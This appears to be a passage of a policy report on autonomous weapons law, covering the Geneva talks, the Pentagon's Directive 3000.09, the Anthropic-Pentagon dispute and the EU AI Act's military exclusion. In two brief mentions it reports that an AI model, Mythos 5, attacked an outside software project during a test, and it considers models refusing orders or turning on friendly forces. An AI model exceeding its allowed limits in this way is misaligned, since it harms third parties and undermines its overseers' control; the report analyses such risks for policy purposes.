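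| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The conference endorsed the September elements and told the Group to use them to write an instrument specifying how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The Group must also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

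The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times reports the word as "elaborate". With either word, Austria can describe the work as preparing for a treaty, and the United States can describe it as drafting guidelines.

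The first session will run from 1 to 5 March 2027 and the second from 30 August to 3 September. The Group will meet for another ten days in 2028, which brings the total to 20. The seven states had wanted more than that for 2027 alone. The Group will have to settle the questions it left open in September, including whether to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

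The mandate does not tell the Group to deal with friendly fire, though nothing obviously prevents a delegation from proposing, for example, that armies test how a weapon behaves around friendly vehicles. But harm to a weapon's own side will probably remain secondary in a text about applying humanitarian law, because it is secondary in the law.

### A "significant achievement" or a "watered-down mandate"

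Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the November decision a "significant achievement". That was a reasonable description, because the Group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself by a deadline. Nakamitsu also said that a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. She said that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, and acknowledged that the decision fell short of the treaty Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026.

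Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". According to Varella, the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations had risen from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March 2026. By September it was 76, including 70 of the Convention's parties, a majority. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The final decision did not commit states to negotiate one.

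The critics still saw some value in the experts' work. In August the ICRC (2026) called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, and in September Human Rights Watch considered even the weakened report enough to begin them. But according to a Lieber Institute article, the report's content did "little more than reiterate existing" law. That criticism is too harsh on the practical measures, such as limits on time and area, which are more specific than the law's general rules. However, these measures are only recommendations, and an army can ignore them without breaking any new rule.

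Nakamitsu's judgement will seem more justified if the Group recommends a protocol in 2028, but the United States and Russia would have to agree, and both still oppose new legal limits. In September, Russia told the preparatory meeting that the Group should remain "a forum for discussions".

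## National rules, above all in the United States

The Geneva text only recommends safeguards, but US Defense Department staff must follow Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is probably the most detailed public rule any country has for autonomous weapons. Its stated aim comes closer than the UN drafts do to addressing the danger that a weapon will attack its own side. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to assess.

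### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements, including attacks on friendly troops, rarer and less harmful. Senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a plain-text copy of the order in an archive of AI laws. Friendly troops are non-targets just as civilians are, so the directive fills a gap in humanitarian law, which leaves an attacker's own soldiers out of the assessment of expected harm.

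The Pentagon's goal is to reduce such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", according to the directive's glossary, which gives no figure for "acceptable". Reviewers might therefore accept a drone that selects its own targets and kills some of a brigade's own soldiers, if it saves many more of them.

An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Suppose a drone has 25 minutes to find and attack a tank in a valley. If it is still searching when the time runs out, it must stop or get more time from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it has to stop. This requirement is firmer than the one in the Geneva report, which calls for an ability to stop a weapon only where feasible. But the drone may still search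 without a link during those 25 minutes.

The directive does not clearly require a way to recall every weapon in flight. It requires clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, but does not specify that these must work after launch. For weapons that use AI, it also adopts the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". A timer arguably doesn't meet this requirement, because it runs out at the same moment whether or not the drone is misbehaving. But a programme office that wanted to leave out the radio could argue that it does.

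Some of the rules address faults that contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003. Operators must get clear feedback on a weapon's status, which might have helped the officer who readied the launchers while they were in automatic mode. The service that owns a weapon must also monitor whether changes in its design or environment require new tests. Such monitoring should catch changes like the Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode among friendly aircraft. Designers must also protect weapons against hacking and tampering, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do.

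The directive requires tests to be realistic, to assume an enemy who adapts, and to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour nobody designed. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. Before a weapon enters service, its developers must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This ability is useful, but each correction could introduce a new fault. The directive sets no number of trials or maximum failure rate. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

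### Who approves a weapon

A new autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's second-highest military officer), take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission, environment or targets have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

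Many weapons do not need this senior review. The table gives some hypothetical cases and how the rules appear to apply to them.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that searches a valley for any tank of one model | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defending anything |
| Missile sent against an enemy tank formation that an officer has picked | No | The directive counts it as semi-autonomous |
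| Ship's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles while its crew can stop it | No | It is a supervised defence of a crewed ship |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | A similar exemption covers uncrewed vessels |
| Automatic gun at a base that fires at people | Yes | The exemption for defensive weapons covers only equipment as a target |
| Naval mine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |

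The exemption for defensive weapons is the most worrying for friendly forces. It presumably covers much of what Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot do, and these systems were involved in several of the best-documented friendly-fire accidents. The exemption has a good reason, since a crew under missile attack needs an automatic defence and can watch what it does, but human supervision didn't prevent a Patriot battery from shooting down the British Tornado. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing rules, but the three senior officials don't have to check that they do.

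The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons, although Mythos 5's attack on a real software project shows that AI agents can exceed their limits in this kind of work. It also doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, because a drone that has passed every test can still kill friendly troops if a planning program sends it to the wrong building.

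The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this loophole when it revised the directive. The waiver does not cover the separate sections on design and testing, so a service that fielded a weapon in a hurry would still have to test it realistically, but fewer senior people would check that it had.

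### Why a human need not be in the loop

People often say the directive guarantees that a person approves every attack. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who studies the valley and decides to launch the drone can satisfy the rule even if the drone then selects its own tanks. The Pentagon also has a procedure for approving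 weapons that attack without a person's approval, which it would not need if a person had to approve each attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also states that, contrary to news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It quotes a 2018 American paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can vary between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon. The official who spoke to NOTUS may have been describing current practice, but a commander could change that practice without breaking the directive.

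### What the directive has achieved

The directive does well on two of the four tests of effective action because it binds everyone in the department and covers harm to the weapon's own side. But it is an order rather than a law, so the department can change or withdraw it.

Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A newer law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, also requires the secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it, the weapon and how long it should last. Congress can then question the waiver but not block it, and the weapon could already be in combat by the time the notice arrives.

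Some senators want to put rules for autonomous weapons into law. A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence act would include some of the directive's testing rules and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving these weapons to Congress. Those reports would be especially valuable because no public register of such accidents exists.

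For now, outsiders can check very little. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and to which weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon stated in 2019, seven years after the directive's first version, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Officials may have reviewed some since then, and the review may have discouraged programme managers from proposing weapons that would need it, but there is no good public evidence of either.

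Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has had better access. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, describes the GAO's October survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

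These results are discouraging but limited. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons. The principles also come from a memo, which is weaker than a formal instruction. However, Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy. Reviewers must also check monitoring, among other things, before a weapon enters service, so a project whose managers don't know whether anyone will monitor it is not ready for that review.

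An earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and repeatedly collecting users' feedback. Both practices might have helped with Patriot, whose design was largely settled before operators could point out its flaws.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the directive has reduced accidents. The Gettysburg shot down an American jet 12 years after the directive first took effect, but its captain decided to fire, so the accident is weak evidence against rules on autonomy. A lack of known accidents with newer weapons would be equally weak evidence for such rules, since the public doesn't know which of those weapons are in use.

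### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its users intend. If Hegseth meant that too, some of those impacts would fall on soldiers near the target. He could still be right that delay would lead to more deaths, but that depends on how often the systems fail, which the Pentagon can learn only by testing them.

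The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future predicts that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor it. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

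The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. Still, if supervisors monitored attacks instead of approving them, friendly troops would depend more on those supervisors noticing errors unprompted, which people often do badly when a machine is usually right.

Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum covers AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, and is mainly meant to speed up its adoption. The updated directive must be consistent with the memorandum. The table compares the memorandum with Directive 3000.09 on the points that matter most to a weapon's users.

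| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim | Reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements | Speed up the use of AI while keeping it reliable and lawful |
| Control | Limits on time and area, and procedures for deactivation | Systems must be "steerable, and controllable" |
| Interference | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering | Also, no company or adversary may be able to disable a system |
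| Testing | Realistic tests, and new tests after changes | Standard methods for testing AI, due within 120 days |
| Friendly fire | Covered by the definition of unintended engagement | Not mentioned |
| Review of the policy | The directive can remain valid for up to 10 years | The directive is to have a review every year |

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. These definitions address the danger of an AI system with the wrong goal more directly than the 2023 directive does. But they are general aims, and the memorandum doesn't explain how to show that a weapon meets them, though it tells agencies to prioritise research on the problem.

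The annual review is an improvement because AI changes quickly. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. But a yearly review could remove safeguards as easily as add them. The memorandum also orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry might consider 3,000 trials around friendly vehicles to be one of them.

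### The missing revision

The 90-day deadline expired on 3 September. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in late July, Tan (2026) still treated the revision as pending and complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. No revision of the 2023 version seems to have become public by early December. If the Pentagon has issued one privately, the law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days.

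Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the previous revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliable weapons. The Army's failure to act on Patriot's test results counts against this argument from self-interest. Horowitz does want Congress to codify the human role in decisions to use force.

On 28 September Hegseth signed a narrower order, a memo to speed up approval of anti-drone weapons, which suggests how the Pentagon now weighs speed against safety. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review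 of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

Much of this is sensible. Delay can kill soldiers, and soldiers died at Tower 22 when the defenders failed to stop a drone attack. The danger is in deciding what counts as the same use. A gun that is safe at a base with no drones of its own may not be safe at one where friendly drones return every hour, even if the gun and the enemy's drones are the same.

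### Senator Gallego's questions

The clearest official warning about friendly fire came a week after Trump's memorandum, in a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote that an update that significantly weakened safeguards and disrupted reviews would risk "friendly fire and civilian harm incidents". He first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, and targeting recommendations from AI software.

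Gallego also raised a possibility that gets little attention in the Geneva drafts. An enemy might deliberately trick an American weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. A well-placed decoy might be enough to do this without hacking the weapon. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried it, but the motive is credible because a single incident could harm the United States far beyond the deaths it caused.

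The letter asked for answers by 26 June. When Gallego spoke to NOTUS in the week after he sent it, before the deadline, he had not heard back from Hegseth's office. The Pentagon's closest public reply was a statement to Bloomberg about the targeting doctrine, not about the letter. An official wrote that the department "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", NDTV reports.

Even if that is true, it does not answer Gallego's first question. The captain of the Gettysburg was in charge when his ship fired on American jets, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait itself decided to fire on the Tornado. Both needed accurate information and time to check it. A better reply would have described how the Pentagon tests weapons around friendly forces, and how often they have failed.

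### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each armed service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A Pentagon memo of 30 November calls for the Autonomous Warfare Command to be partly operational by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM,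 As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is doubtful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president could create the command under existing law, though Congress might need to grant the command's planned budget and purchasing powers.

The command could make weapons safer for their users. The office planning it is to test a way of buying weapons that connects operators with developers and manufacturers. Soldiers who can tell programmers about a near miss may get a fix within days, much as Ukrainian units shaped the Delta software. But Greenberg Traurig notes that the same office can already influence testing priorities, and its job is to get large numbers of cheap drones into service quickly. The memo's mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, includes speed, scale and cost, but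 not safety. The command's effect on safety will depend a good deal on whether someone outside it can delay a weapon that has not passed its tests.

### Britain, Israel, China and Russia

Britain's published policy is the closest to the American one. A Ministry of Defence paper from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise in real time or set the weapon's limits in advance, so Britain, like the United States, does not require a human in the loop for every attack. The ministry also wants its AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and since 2024 its staff have had to follow a directive on AI, JSP 936. These rules address malfunction and hacking, but in more general terms than the American time and area limits.

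Israel has taken the position that international law does not require human control of autonomous weapons, but it has not published rules for using them. It may well have strict internal rules, but soldiers' families and allied armies can't read them. Israel also gives an assurance that these weapons will operate as programmed, but much of the problem of losing control is that they might not.

China has addressed loss of control most explicitly. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without any human control throughout its task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Two of these describe a weapon that its own side can't stop or can no longer predict. But if a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, which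 seems to be the intended meaning, very few would qualify. A drone that nobody can recall would be allowed if it lacked any one of the other four features, such as indiscriminate killing. The paper is a proposal to other states, and no known public Chinese order applies such limits to the country's own army in comparable detail.

The safeguards in Russia's 2024 submission cover malfunction and enemy takeover. One of them, an emergency command to end a mission, directly addresses loss of control. But the experimental drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antenna to receive such a command.

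## Voluntary pledges, company limits and civil AI laws

Like Russia's list of safeguards, most international pledges on military AI are weak because nobody has to carry them out. A company can set firmer limits by writing them into a contract, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. European legislators made many AI safeguards compulsory, but not for weapons.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. The final text addresses the danger to a weapon's own side more directly than most of the Geneva drafts do. It says states should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, for instance by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate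 unintended behavior". These safeguards would help whether a drone had misidentified a friendly truck or was pursuing a badly set goal. States should also train operators to resist automation bias and, if a system keeps learning, check that its safety features still work.

The first version of the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), issued on 16 February, was stronger because it asked states to "design and engineer" their military AI so that they could deactivate it. The final version mentions deactivation only as an example of an appropriate safeguard, so an army could endorse it and still decide that a recall link was inappropriate for a drone that flies where signals are jammed.

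The Declaration added little for American troops, because its wording on deactivation closely follows a 2020 Pentagon principle that Directive 3000.09 already applies to weapons. It could matter more to them when they fight beside allies. An American pilot flying past another country's missile battery depends on that country's testing and training, which the pilot doesn't control.

Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023, and the number had risen to nearly 60 by the end of 2024. Russia and China were not among them. The Declaration is not legally binding and sets up no inspections, so a pilot's government would have to rely on the ally's assurances. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn but has shown little public interest, and the Declaration's practical standing in December 2026 is unclear.

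### Three summits and fewer signatures

A separate summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same week as the Declaration. Each summit produced a non-binding document for governments to endorse. The approximate endorsement totals for the first two come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
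| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña, in Spain, signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45 and includes Britain, Ukraine and Türkiye, but not Russia, India or Israel. Several delegates told Waldersee (2026), in the same article, that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The drop in signatures may therefore reflect strain in the alliance more than objections to the declaration's content, which was mild.

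The document has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and robust testing and training. Better testing and clearer command might have saved the British Tornado crew in 2003. But signatories agreed to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so an army can withhold its test results from allies whose aircraft fly near its missiles. Türkiye also signed the document, though in Geneva it opposed any text that created new duties, which suggests that the principles require little.

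### Human control of nuclear launch

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. The first version of the Political Declaration also included that promise, but the final version omitted it.

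China has refused to sign two of the three summit documents, so its agreement with the United States is notable. Several things made this promise easier than one about drones:

- Leaders want to keep this decision for themselves. No president gains by letting software start a nuclear war, whereas a brigade commander may gain a good deal from a drone that attacks without a link.
- Neither country had to give up a weapon or a tactic that it was known to be using.
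- There is usually more time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute.
- A mistaken launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation on the country that made it, so the danger to the launching side is impossible to ignore.

Some incentives work against human control. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, known as Perimeter, that reportedly automated part of the process. Russia is not known to have made a pledge like the one in Lima.

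The Lima promise also covers only the decision, and a person can make a disastrous decision based on false information. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If a modern warning system presented a more convincing false attack, a leader could order a launch without breaking the promise. The broader 2022 wording protects better because it also covers the information that reaches the leader.

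### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic asked for a limit that would have applied to software a military was already using. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

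In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to comply.

The company's chief executive refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). His argument about weapons was mostly practical. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them, and that supplying them for that purpose would put "America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He said the Pentagon had not taken up an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

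This is the same concern about weapons turning on their users, and it came from a company with a commercial reason to praise its product. Five months later, the company's Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a test, which makes the caution look reasonable. But the restriction would have been hard to enforce because it was purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

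### Why the Pentagon objected

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That wording still allows a weapon to choose its own targets after an officer launches it, so the Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed about some weapons. Their larger disagreement was over who sets the limit. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and he too appealed to the lives of American troops.

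Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more specific reason. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's restrictions. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a crew with one minute to stop a missile would not have time to call a supplier.

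Michael also feared that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during a war. According to media reports in the court record, the company had asked a contractor about the use of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Justice Department argued in court that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what they could do with Claude and could disable military systems during operations.

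Anthropic and the Pentagon each described a way AI can get soldiers killed. Anthropic worried that a model could attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon worried that one could stop working when its users needed it. President Trump's June memorandum later addressed the Pentagon's worry by ordering that no company be able to disable a military system.

### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. The label is meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Anthropic challenged both designations.

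One law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside Anthropic's designation under this law and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

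The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as covering manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude in training, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not keep using old models "trapped in amber". They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted deception and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or become a national security threat.

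The rulings are compatible on the technical facts. Anthropic cannot access a model the military is already running, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. Tests can miss rare behaviour, so a new version could pass them and still refuse a lawful order in battle. That risk is the Pentagon's best argument against relying on Anthropic, but it is also a good argument for Anthropic's restriction, because a model that passed the same tests could also attack a friendly platoon.

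Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

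The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But on 20 November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

### What the other suppliers accepted

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the terms (Warren, 2026). OpenAI has published part of its contract, and a press report describes part of Google's.

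| Supplier | Known term on autonomous weapons | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its AI will not "independently direct" them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Pentagon policy does not require a person to control each attack |
| Google (reported) | Its AI "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control | Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions |
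| SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | Lawful operational use | Any further limits are secret |

OpenAI presents its terms as stronger than Anthropic's. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models will run only in the cloud, with safety software it controls and its own security-cleared staff involved. This lets OpenAI check for itself how the military uses its models, which Anthropic could not do. The cloud rule also keeps the models out of drones that search for targets without a communications link.

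OpenAI overstates its case, though, when it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. An AI agent on a distant server could choose targets and send simple drones to attack them without a person approving the strikes. OpenAI's staff and software might notice, but the contract's wording would apparently allow the operation if the Pentagon's policy did.

OpenAI also believes that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this is probably wrong, based on the published wording and long-standing contract law. The sentence on testing names the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence on human control gives no date. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the contract's requirement for human control might well be relaxed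 too.

Google's agreement requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a press report that The Jerusalem Post cites and that Reuters could not verify. After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Withdrawing limits what Google itself builds, but other companies can still compete.

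None of these limits is known to have stopped a weapon. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading general-purpose AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The recognition software in small attack drones is much simpler and mostly comes from other firms. Company limits would matter most if an army let a general-purpose model plan and launch attacks, but the Pentagon has shown that it may act against a supplier that insists on such limits.

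### European laws that leave weapons out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains several of the safeguards that soldiers near an autonomous weapon would want. For "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 14 requires that a supervisor be able to halt the system with "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure". It also requires providers to make supervisors aware of automation bias. Other articles require automatic logs, accuracy and protection against hacking.

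Article 2(3) excludes weapons from these rules. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private company. The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so an army can put an unmodified civilian program into a drone used only for war and have no obligations under the Act for that use.

The word "exclusively" leaves some indirect protection. Suppose a company sells the same vehicle-recognition program to traffic authorities and an army. According to the Act's introductory notes, the law covers a system with both purposes, and the company must follow the rules for its civilian use. The army might then get better-tested software, but the tests would concern traffic, and the Act would not require anyone to check whether the program can tell a friendly tank from an enemy one.

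The same notes justify the exclusion partly by calling public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. That is reasonable in principle, but in practice it leaves soldiers to rely on humanitarian law, which barely addresses friendly fire, and on the unfinished talks in Geneva.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding, and countries outside Europe can join. Under Article 3(4), however, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from its work.

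Neither text prevents a country from setting stricter rules for its own forces. A parliament that wanted its army's drones to have a stop function and tamper-resistant logs could borrow much of the wording from the AI Act. But it would have to decide what the stop function should do when the enemy jams the link.

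## Whether a treaty could be made to work

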